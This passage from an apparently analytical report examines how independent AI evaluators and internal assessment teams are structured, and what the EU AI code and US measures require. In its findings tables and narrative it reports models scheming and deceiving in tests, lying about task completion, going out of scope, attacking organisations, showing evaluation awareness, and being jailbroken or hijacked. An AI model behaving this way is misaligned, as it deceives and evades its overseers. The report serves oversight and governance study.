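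OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-level" access in September. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, called the assessments much less independent than OpenAI suggested. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but agrees they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

### How the terms compare with the open letter

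The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September. The letter cites public support for embedded evaluation from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, as well as Amodei and Altman. Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have named evaluators so far.

The table compares three arrangements with the letter's five minimum conditions. The second condition concerns a developer's whole programme, so both of Anthropic's evaluators have the same entry for it.

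| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full editorial control; no ownership by AI developers, other significant business with them or pay that depends on findings | Largely met, subject to redactions | Not met, because of the commercial partnership | Largely met, subject to redactions |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to report disagreements | Partly met; only METR has the deepest access | Partly met; only METR has the deepest access | Partly met; four organisations, mostly with separate tasks |
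| Open methods, findings and terms; direct contact with the board; narrow, time-limited redactions | Partly met; time limits and board access unclear | Unclear; reporting rules unsettled in September | Partly met; contact with a board committee, but broad redactions and no publication on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Partly met; donations fund METR, but legal protection is unclear | Not met on funding, since Anthropic pays | Partly met; no payment to lose, but legal protection is unclear |
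| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other third parties' data | Nearly met; model architecture and legally privileged information are also excluded | Not met so far; Anthropic describes the access as more limited | Not met, by Transluce's own account |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to having evaluators work inside the company. Its biggest gap may be access to the model's architecture. A new design could change how much of its reasoning a model writes out in readable text, and so how well anyone can monitor the model. An evaluator who can't see the design might have to infer such a change from the model's behaviour.

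Transluce's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers much more than the letter would permit. These terms still give OpenAI less control than the contract excerpts it published in 2025, which required written approval of the text. OpenAI has also promised Apollo that it will not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

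### The risk of adopting the company's view

An evaluator who spends months inside a company learns things that an outsider would miss, but she also comes to know and perhaps like the people she is judging. She may start to accept their assumptions about which risks matter. The earlier calculation about softened reports can also show how much of this bias would cancel the benefit. If m is the chance that she misses a dangerous capability and s the chance that she softens an unfavourable finding, a dangerous model gets a clean report with probability

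P(clean report) = m + (1 − m)·s

Suppose an outsider misses the capability 30% of the time and never softens a finding, while an embedded evaluator misses it only 10% of the time. The embedded evaluator's reports are more informative as long as she softens fewer than about 22% of her findings, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, but better access may outweigh some loss of independence.

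METR's study of AI research at Anthropic gives some evidence on both effects. The researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included unreleased models, although its interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also said that its understanding of what might slow progress had changed several times during the work, so a two-week assessment could have ended with a view that METR later abandoned.

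Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated this as very weak evidence. But METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, as Zvi notes, and it ended up agreeing with many of McCandlish's conclusions. The data may well have persuaded the team, though Anthropic's redactions make this hard for readers to check.

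Some of METR's ties to developers also predate the embedded programme. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors have had two problems that embedded evaluators might also face. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that supervisors had been too deferential. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's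 own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

Those supervisors had legal powers but did not use them well. METR has no such powers, and Gyges points out that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who are rotated. He expects that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

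METR could copy the rotation by replacing part of its embedded team every few months and having staff who had never worked at Anthropic review the team's conclusions. Each newcomer would need time to learn Anthropic's systems, which would be a significant burden for a team of six. The reviewers would also need to see the unredacted evidence, so Anthropic would have to trust more people with it.

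## When an internal team is independent enough

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with nearly an employee's access. The Frontier Model Forum also allows a developer's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they have expertise in systemic risks (dangers to society at large) and are sufficiently independent of the internal teams "running capability assessment and mitigations". The Forum does not define "sufficiently".

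The Forum asks for assessors to be separate from the staff who test the model for dangerous capabilities and the staff who work on its safeguards, rather than from the researchers who train it. In the same document, it asks only that people who rerun a developer's tests be independent of the development process. The stricter condition makes sense because an open-ended assessment is supposed to add a different method, and a colleague from the capability assessment team would probably use the developer's existing one.

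Taken literally, the condition would let an engineer assess a model she had trained, since she belongs to neither team. The Frontier Model Forum presumably took it for granted that assessors would be separate from the people who train the model, because its guidance on capability assessments says that most frontier developers already keep their assessment teams apart from the teams that develop models. A sensible reading therefore requires the internal assessor to be separate from everyone who trained the model, wrote its capability tests or worked on its safeguards.

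### What goes wrong without separation

Someone who wrote the capability tests may repeat the tests' mistakes in good faith. OpenAI's four High-level biology tests are all based on the assumption that novices mainly lack laboratory skill. If their author designed a fifth test, she would probably start from the same assumption, so its result would add little to the other four. The error correlation r in the earlier formula for two tests that both miss a capability would be close to 1.

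Someone who tests safeguards they built is likely to miss the attacks they overlooked when building them, and has a motive not to report failures. Suppose attackers can disguise a harmful request in ten equally common ways, and an engineer builds a filter that blocks only the eight she thought of. If she tests it against those eight, it scores 100%, although it stops only 80% of real attempts. A colleague who found the other two would also find it easier to report them, because the colleague didn't build the filter.

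Researchers who trained the model may want it released on time. The Forum describes how some developers reduce this pressure by also separating the people who conduct assessments from those who decide on release. Some appoint methodology reviewers to challenge the assumptions and analysis behind a capability assessment. These reviewers might be independent enough to satisfy the Forum, but their work is confirmation because they examine tests that already exist.

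Separation also makes useful information harder to get. The author of a test knows which questions turned out to be ambiguous, and the engineer who built a filter knows where she ran out of time. An internal assessor can interview both, probably more easily than an outsider could, as long as they don't choose the tests or edit the conclusions.

### How other fields define internal independence

Engineers who check software have dealt with this problem for decades. IEEE, an engineering association, first published its standard 1012, on verification and validation, in 1986, and the active edition is from 2024 (IEEE, 2025). In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) rated several arrangements for technical, managerial and financial independence. Later editions may have changed the ratings, but the reasons for them still apply.

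An assessor is technically independent if she does not share the developers' assumptions and tools. She is managerially independent if she decides what to examine and how, and financially independent if the developers can't cut her budget. IEEE rated the independence of internal teams as only "conditional" in all three respects. Internal teams may overlook an error because they share the assumption that hid it from the developers. They also use the same tools and procedures as the developers, and feel pressure from their peers. The development group controls their budget and can take money from it when a project runs into trouble.

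IEEE gave its lowest independence rating, "minimal", to staff who work side by side with the developers and attend the same reviews. It calls this arrangement "embedded", but these staff are the developer's own employees, unlike METR's team at Anthropic, who were outsiders. The rating matters for AI companies because their safety researchers and model developers often work closely together.

IEEE describes internal checking as suitable when nobody has specified a degree of independence and the benefit of the staff's knowledge of the system outweighs the loss of objectivity. The Forum's condition requires independence but does not specify a degree.

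NASA shows that an organisation can remove some of these weaknesses without hiring outsiders. *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, describes an in-house verification facility whose funding and management are separate from those of the projects it checks. Projects in the most critical categories must be checked unless NASA's head of safety grants an exception, after a board of advisers has considered the request. One revision weakened this arrangement slightly by moving the power to select additional projects for checking from the head of safety to the head of the mission directorate, who is also responsible for the missions.

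An AI developer would find NASA's arrangement harder to copy. NASA runs many missions, so delaying one does not threaten the agency. A developer may get most of its income from one flagship model, in which case every budget in the company, including the assessors', depends on that model's release.

The international standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, is stricter about who may inspect what. Its 2012 edition distinguishes three types of body. A Type A body is an independent third party, so an internal assessor could not qualify. A Type B body is a separate, identifiable part of a company that inspects only for that company, and its inspectors may not design, make or sell the things they inspect. A Type C body can be less separate, but the same person may not make an item and inspect it. A permanent internal assessment team could resemble Type B, while a researcher who leaves her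 usual team for a month to test a colleague's model is closer to Type C.

Bank regulators also considered whether anyone acts on the findings. In 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks to subject their financial models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Such people need the right incentives, competence, and enough influence in the bank. The regulators wanted validators to have no stake in whether a model passed, but they let a model's developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. An AI assessor could meet all three of IEEE's criteria and still lack the influence to get a model changed.

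Internal audit is one way to get that influence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a part of the company that checks governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. The head of internal audit proposes a plan, and the board approves it. Managers can dispute a finding but can't stop it from reaching the board.

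Auditors who have moved from a technical team should also not check controls they recently helped design. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, sets a gap of 12 months. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so 12 months would span about three releases. But a capability test can stay in use much longer than a model. For AI, it would be better to bar whoever wrote a test from judging its results for as long as the developer uses the test.

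### A checklist

These fields suggest eight conditions for internal assessors. A condition is necessary if, without it, someone with a stake in the model's release could change the result or keep it from the people who need it. The other conditions make an assessment more thorough or easier to trust.

| Condition | Main precedent | Status | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part in the work under assessment | ISO/IEC 17020; internal audit | Necessary | The authors of the model's tests and safeguards, compared with the assessment team |
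| Own choice of method | IEEE's managerial independence | Necessary | A written mandate; tests that managers did not request |
| Separate reporting line and budget | IEEE; NASA | Necessary | Who hires, reviews and can dismiss the head of the team; who can cut its computing budget |
| Pay and promotion that don't depend on release | Bank model validation | Necessary for bonuses and promotion; disclosure for shares | Bonus criteria; shareholdings |
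| Route to the board | Internal audit | Necessary | Regular meetings with directors, without managers present |
| Guaranteed access | Internal audit | Helps | The requests the team made, and how long managers took to answer |
| Formal protection from retaliation | Whistleblowing policies | Helps | A policy, and its use in past cases |
| A record that outsiders can inspect | Audit records | Helps; necessary if the public is to rely on the result | A list of every assessment, with dates and versions |

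A route to the board matters even when a team has a separate reporting line, because most reporting lines inside a company end with the chief executive, who usually also approves major releases. A team with its own manager and budget can still answer, two levels up, to the person most interested in launching the model. A route to the board lets the team bypass that person. Directors may not act, and they also have an interest in the company's success, but they are less involved in the launch schedule.

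Guaranteed access has more effect on how much an assessor can find than on her judgement. If managers refuse to give her an early checkpoint, she can test another version and report the refusal. But if they withdraw access because of what she found, that affects her independence. The mandate should therefore set a minimum level of access that only the board can reduce.

Protection from retaliation is listed only as helpful because a policy alone can't do much. A manager who wants to remove a critic can usually give another reason. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell retaliation from legitimate discipline when the evidence is private. It probably helps more if the people responsible for the release can't dismiss the assessor. A formal policy is still useful for junior staff, who have the most to fear.

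The record helps prevent a company from publishing only the results it likes. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and the company commissions five internal assessments that each independently have a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The company could truthfully publish one such result and still mislead readers. If outsiders can see all five assessments in the record, they can ask about the other four.

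The Forum describes a stronger version of this practice, in which some developers write down the research questions, scoring and analysis before a capability assessment begins. This stops testers from changing the criteria afterwards. The Forum also warns that testers often discover the limits of an experiment while running it, so a fixed plan can hinder them. This is a bigger problem in an open-ended assessment, where following up on surprises is part of the work. An internal assessor could instead register the start date, model version, question and budget, and leave her methods open.

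Outsiders also need to see that a team is independent. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, guidance for Malaysian public agencies that hire software checkers, cites the 2012 edition of IEEE's standard and asks for independence "both in reality and perceptions". An AI developer's board might reasonably trust a team it meets every month, but a team that is independent enough for the board may not be independent enough for members of the public, who can't meet it.

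A company can also satisfy a checklist on paper without following it in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies but left a known vulnerability unpatched. The best test of an internal team is probably to ask who received its last unwelcome finding, how quickly they received it, and what happened to the people who reported it.

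### What AI developers have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only what 12 AI companies had promised in their safety frameworks. A company may do more or less than this in practice.

Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% for internal audit of AI risks. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its general internal audit covers its framework, though it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only compliance with procedures. For risk governance overall, the median company scored 20%. A company that matched the best promise any competitor had made on each point would score 75%. Most developers could do much better by adopting these practices, which are already common in banking and aviation.

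OpenAI's structure comes closest to "effective challenge". Its Safety Advisory Group reviews capability and safeguard reports and makes recommendations. A committee of the board can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. But OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group's participation. The group mainly reviews other teams' reports, so it is better suited to receiving an open-ended assessment than to carrying one out.

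### Two internal teams

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. In 2025, it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR read a draft of that review before writing its own.

Google DeepMind describes its assurance evaluations as arm's-length internal tests that inform release decisions. Evaluators outside the model development team run the tests, keep the prompts from the developers, and share only general findings, so that the developers can't train the model to pass.

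The table applies the checklist to both. "Not public" means the company's framework and model reports do not appear to settle the point. The entries on Anthropic's policy describe the version before the company rewrote it in February 2026.

| Condition | Anthropic, Alignment Stress-Testing | Google DeepMind, assurance evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| No part in the work under assessment | Reviews other teams' work; members' earlier roles not public | Separate from model development, but part of Google's own assessment |
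| Own choice of method | Yes in its research; reviews start from the company's report | Largely standard tests; freedom to depart from them not public |
| Separate reporting line and budget | Not public | Not public |
| Pay and promotion that don't depend on release | Not public | Not public |
| Route to the board | Board received capability and safeguard reports; a direct route for the team not public | Framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
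| Guaranteed access | Not public | Not public |
| Formal protection from retaliation | Anonymous reporting and protection promised | Little in the framework |
| A record that outsiders can inspect | Published its review of the sabotage report; full list of reviews not public | Summary results in model reports |

The assurance evaluations show why the Forum's wording matters. The evaluators are well separated from the people who build the model, and the secret prompts are a strength. But they run part of the developer's own evaluation suite, so an open-ended assessment would have to come from someone else at Google, or from an evaluator whom the company had excused from running the standard tests.

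Anthropic's team is a better candidate. It exists to find failures, and it has published criticism of Anthropic's work. But its sabotage review was confirmatory, because it examined an argument that Anthropic had already written. The team's research on how alignment methods can fail is closer to open-ended assessment. The team would fit the Forum's description well if Anthropic gave it time to choose its own tests of each major model and published the results, and if the unknown entries in the table turned out to be favourable.

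Anthropic's policy had a weak point in its reporting channels. Staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approved training and release decisions. Anthropic promised that reports about the officer's conduct could go to the board. But an assessor who disagreed with a release decision would not necessarily be accusing the officer of misconduct, so she might not have been able to take her report to the board.

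The number of "not public" entries is informative because a company could fill in most of them in a page without revealing anything about its models. For example, it could publish who can dismiss the head of the team and who sets the team's budget.

### In-house, shared or outsourced

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit department, and a company has the same choice when it staffs an internal assessment team. An in-house team consists of employees. In a co-sourced team, an internal head of audit keeps control of the plan and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. In an outsourced team, an outside firm does nearly all the work and the company provides a coordinator.

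In-house staff carry the lowest risk of leaks because they work within the company's existing security. They also build up knowledge of the company and can check whether managers have fixed earlier problems. Their main weakness is that outsiders may see them as judging their own work. Outsourcing looks more independent and is quicker to set up, but the company has to share its most sensitive information, and the outside firm may also sell it consulting. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later split the work between its own staff and an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

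For frontier AI, Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can call on outside specialists. This has clear advantages for security and expertise, but it suits open-ended assessment only if the specialists are free to choose their own methods within an agreed area. If the internal head plans the tests and the specialists only carry them out, their work is what the Forum calls supplementation.

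What the specialists see also matters. A company can restrict the most sensitive evidence to its own auditors and give the specialists written answers. Gomez and colleagues give the example of METR's sabotage review, in which METR relied mainly on answers to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying evidence. That can be a fair compromise, but readers may trust the review more than the checking justifies because a well-known outside organization took part. The published report should distinguish the facts the specialists verified from those they took from the company.

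Internal audit's usual timetable would also be too slow. Auditors typically examine high-risk areas once a year. Even a "rapid assurance" review, which provides only limited confidence, takes six to eight weeks, or about half the time between major releases. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date much faster than findings about reporting lines and decision rights. A developer could therefore have its assessment team test models continuously and its auditors check once a year that the team still meets the conditions in the checklist.

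### Can an employee be independent of the company's interest in release?

No reporting line can remove an employee's ties to her company. She depends on it for her salary, and at many AI companies she also owns shares. Suppose an assessor's shares are worth $2 million, and she finds a problem that would delay a release and lower the company's value by 1%. Reporting it would cost her $20,000, even if her manager is honest and her bonus doesn't depend on the launch. She may also believe in the company's mission and trust the colleagues who built the model.

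The shares can also make her more careful. If releasing a dangerous model would ruin the company, she has a financial reason to stop the release. That incentive works only for harms that the company would pay for, so it is much weaker when the damage would be hard to trace to one developer's model, such as when a model helps a careful criminal.

A company could reduce the conflict of interest created by assessors' shareholdings by paying them entirely in cash. This would be expensive when shares are rising fast, and good researchers might refuse the job. Disclosing the shareholdings is cheaper, and directors could then give less weight to a reassuring report from an assessor with a large holding, but that assessor would still have a financial reason to write one. An internal assessor can never be fully independent, which is why ISO/IEC 17020 reserves Type A, its most independent category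 of inspection body, for outsiders.

The main argument for using employees anyway is that they have more access to the model, and have it earlier. Outside assessors often start near the end of development, and Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. The Forum points out that some capabilities, such as deceiving testers or taking unexpected actions in a controlled setting, could be dangerous before release. At that stage, an internal team may be the only one with access to the model. The team can test a checkpoint, suggest a change to the training, and test again a week later.

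Embedded evaluators weaken this argument, since they can have much of an insider's access while working for an outside employer. But most AI developers still have none. For those developers, the realistic alternative to an imperfect internal assessment during training is often no separate assessment.

An employee's interest in release is a more serious objection when the company asks others to accept her reassurance than when it is trying to find its own mistakes, which is when her knowledge matters most.

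### Which claims still need an outsider

An internal team's warnings deserve more trust than its reassurances. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The team's tests detect the capability 70% of the time when it is present and give a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. If the team is fully honest, an alarm raises the reader's estimate to about 93%.

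Suppose that pressure turns half of all alarms, true or false, into clean reports. An alarm that is still reported raises the estimate to 93%, as before, because the pressure reduces true and false alarms in the same proportion. But a clean report loses much of its value, as in the earlier calculation about softened reports. The numbers are illustrative, but pressure that works mainly in favour of release will always weaken clean reports more than alarms.

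An internal team that meets the five necessary conditions can therefore support the claim that a model has a dangerous capability or behaves badly in some situation. Outsiders can take such a finding seriously even if they know little about the team, because it goes against the company's interest. The team's findings can also inform decisions inside the company, such as whether to add a safeguard, delay the next stage of training or restrict which employees use a model. Directors who know how the team works can also rely on its results when it finds no problem, with some allowance for shared assumptions.

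A company needs an outside assessor if it wants to assure the public that a model is safe to release or that its safeguards will withstand attack. Otherwise, the public has to trust a negative result from people with an interest in finding nothing wrong. Without having to repeat the whole assessment, the outsider can choose some of the tests, rerun a sample of the internal team's work, and check the register for results the company did not publish.

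An internal team is unsuitable for assessing some claims, however well the company protects the team. An employee can't credibly certify that her own managers reported test results honestly or kept their safety promises. She also can't fairly compare her company's model with a competitor's, because she has a stake in the result and usually has more access to her own company's model.

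## How findings affect releases and what the law requires

External assessors usually report first to the company whose model they tested. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside groups sent Anthropic summaries of their early findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that the company's staff could try to reproduce them. Google DeepMind's external assessors choose their own methods, but the company's internal experts rate how serious the results are and write the report. OpenAI lets assessors check its summary of their work for factual accuracy, but has the final say over what goes into the system card.

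The developer decides whether to release the model. No outside assessor is known to have held a veto over a major developer's release, so a finding affects a release only if it persuades the developer or gives a government grounds to act.

### Findings that changed something

A finding changes a decision if the developer would otherwise have done something else. Outsiders can rarely see this directly, but they can check whether the developer's staff already knew about the problem and whether anything happened afterwards.

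In the best-known case, Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against deploying it, even inside the company. Apollo had found high rates of scheming and deception in situations where deception was useful to the model. Anthropic disclosed this in its Claude 4 system card in May 2025 and released a later version of the model. Its own tests had also found early snapshots too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem it said further training had largely fixed. Anthropic might therefore have held back the snapshot even without Apollo's advice, which makes the case weaker evidence that outside findings affect releases.

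Vulnerabilities that government testers reported in 2025 had clearer effects. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI described two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the systems it could reach in a session, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

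The table adds cases from earlier sections.

| Finding | What followed | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo: frequent deception by an early Claude Opus 4 snapshot (2025) | Anthropic released a later version | Unclear, since Anthropic had found related problems itself |
| CAISI: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent (2025) | OpenAI fixed them within one business day | Changed the product's security |
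| Government testers: universal jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards (2025) | Anthropic restructured the safeguards | Changed the safeguards |
| METR: weaknesses in the biology tests for gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI corrected a test and reran the models | Changed the evidence, but OpenAI still released the models |
| Apollo: too much evaluation awareness to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally (2026) | Anthropic explained this in the system card | No known effect |
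| Apollo: GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples (2026) | OpenAI published the result | No known effect |
| UK AISI: GPT-6 Astra went out of scope in 12% of simulated runs (2026) | OpenAI published the result in the system card | No known effect |

The findings that had a clear effect concerned specific flaws that engineers could fix without delaying anything. Findings about a model's general tendencies are harder to act on because changing them may require more training and another round of tests. The findings in the last three cases had no known effect, but developers may have made changes without announcing them.

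Assessors could make their influence easier to judge by asking the developer, before testing begins, what result would delay the release. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous capability. The assessor's test detects the capability 70% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. An alarm would raise the developer's estimate to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.045), or about 61%. That could change the decision if the developer would delay the release at 50%, but not if it would delay only at 70%. In the second case, no result from this test alone could change the decision, and the assessor would do better to work on a more accurate test.

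### What the EU's code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on outside assessment. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models and treats open-ended testing and external evaluation as separate duties.

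Under Measure 3.2 of the code, a developer's evaluations must "include open-ended testing of the model" to look for unexpected behaviours, the limits of its capabilities and emergent properties. The developer's own staff can do this testing, and the code sets no minimum amount.

Appendix 3.5 requires developers to have independent external evaluators test the model as well. This is part of the full risk assessment developers must complete before putting a model on the EU market. There are two exceptions.

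The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, the model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the two that would materially increase the risk. The developer can disregard small gains in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

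This exception could let a model avoid outside testing for a long time. A model on the market before the code appeared can serve as the reference, even if no outsider tested it. Each new model can also become the reference for the next, so several small gains could add up. The code partly guards against this by ruling out the exception whenever there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

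The second exception applies if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and agree to protect any confidential business information they need to see. A developer that uses this exception has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer also has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

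The second exception is important because the field is short of assessors. A developer could also make its search fail by offering terms that a careful assessor would refuse, such as letting the developer block her report. To notice this, the AI Office would need to see the terms as well as the public call.

### Access and publication under the code

Developers must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the risk and the method, this can include activations, gradients, reasoning traces, a helpful-only version of the model, relevant training data and past test results. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts and results without the evaluators' permission.

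A call for assessors lasting 20 business days, followed by an assessment of the same length, takes eight weeks, so a developer that waits until a model is nearly finished before looking for an assessor will have to delay the release or argue that it qualifies for an exception.

The code defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. An internal team can't meet this definition, even if it is independent enough for the Frontier Model Forum. How the definition treats fees is less clear. A large firm that receives one modest payment hardly depends on the developer, but a small non-profit that gets half its income from the developer probably does. Accenture's business with Anthropic would also raise the question of financial dependence.

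After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the reasoning traces of both where available. "Similarly safe" models are also exempt from this requirement. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Its disclosure policy may not let it delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

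OpenAI's 2025 contract terms would be hard to reconcile with that limit, but the limit appears only in the clause on testing after release. For assessments before release, the code requires developers to give the AI Office any available external reports, within existing confidentiality obligations and in a way that lets the assessors keep control over publication. It does not specify how long a developer may delay publication of these reports.

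### Who chooses the method, and who decides

The code does not specify whether the assessor or the developer chooses the method of an external evaluation. Some clauses suggest that the assessor does. For example, the 20-day period is meant to give evaluators time to "design and/or adapt" tests as well as run them, which would make little sense if the developer always supplied the tests. But the definition of independence protects the assessor's conclusions and recommendations and does not mention her methods.

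A developer could therefore hire an outside firm to run a biology benchmark of the developer's choosing, have its own staff do the open-ended testing, and claim to have met both duties. That would arguably miss the purpose of the code, which is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Adding a sentence that lets external evaluators make the final decision on at least part of their tests would remove the doubt.

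The developer decides whether to release the model. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with the release only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. It then has to send the AI Office an unredacted report that explains, among other things, whether and how the external evaluators' input affected the decision. This explanation could show which findings affected the decision and which the developer only published. But the developer has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to deal with the risks, so the public may never see the explanation.

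The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. It normally receives the report by the day the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full version up to 15 business days later. The interim version has to justify the release but does not have to include the external evaluators' own reports, so the AI Office might not read those until three weeks after the launch.

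### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Before then, it relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not offered access to Claude Mythos after four or five meetings about it.

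The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date may be when the requests became public, since Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about them that weekend.

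The European Commission sent AI companies a set of questions about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, Mondaq reports. Virkkunen said the questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. She added in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* that the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how external evaluations should be done. That guidance could determine who chooses the evaluation method.

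In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

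Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies soon, though possibly not until January. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the Commission has asked whether companies arrange proper outside assessments, but it does not seem to have penalised anyone for not doing so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

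The Commission can also test models itself or appoint experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand source code, model weights and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so the developer can't see the tests. This is potentially the most open-ended assessment in the law, because the Commission, not the developer, sets the objectives and picks the assessors. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

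The Commission must consider whether its experts had contracts with the developer, or with any other AI provider, during at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced assessors have had such contracts. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but a strict reading would leave the Commission with few people to appoint.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the EU market before formal proceedings begin if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. To do this, the Commission needs a prima facie finding (sufficient initial evidence) that the developer has broken the AI Act. An assessor's report could supply part of that evidence, but a dangerous result is not enough unless it also indicates a breach.

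The Commission will struggle to find breaches if it relies on what companies tell it. Civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on developers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

### The American measures

The main US measures mostly cover audits or require companies to disclose what they do. None of those in the table gives assessors a right to test a model using their own methods.

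| Measure | What it asks for | Type |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, and report on each new frontier model, including how far third parties took part in assessing it | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar published frameworks, and reports of safety incidents | Disclosure |
| California's AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors, and a way to report misconduct by them | Rules for auditors |
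| California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025 | Private bodies approved by the state certify how developers manage risk | Audit against set criteria |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary audit |

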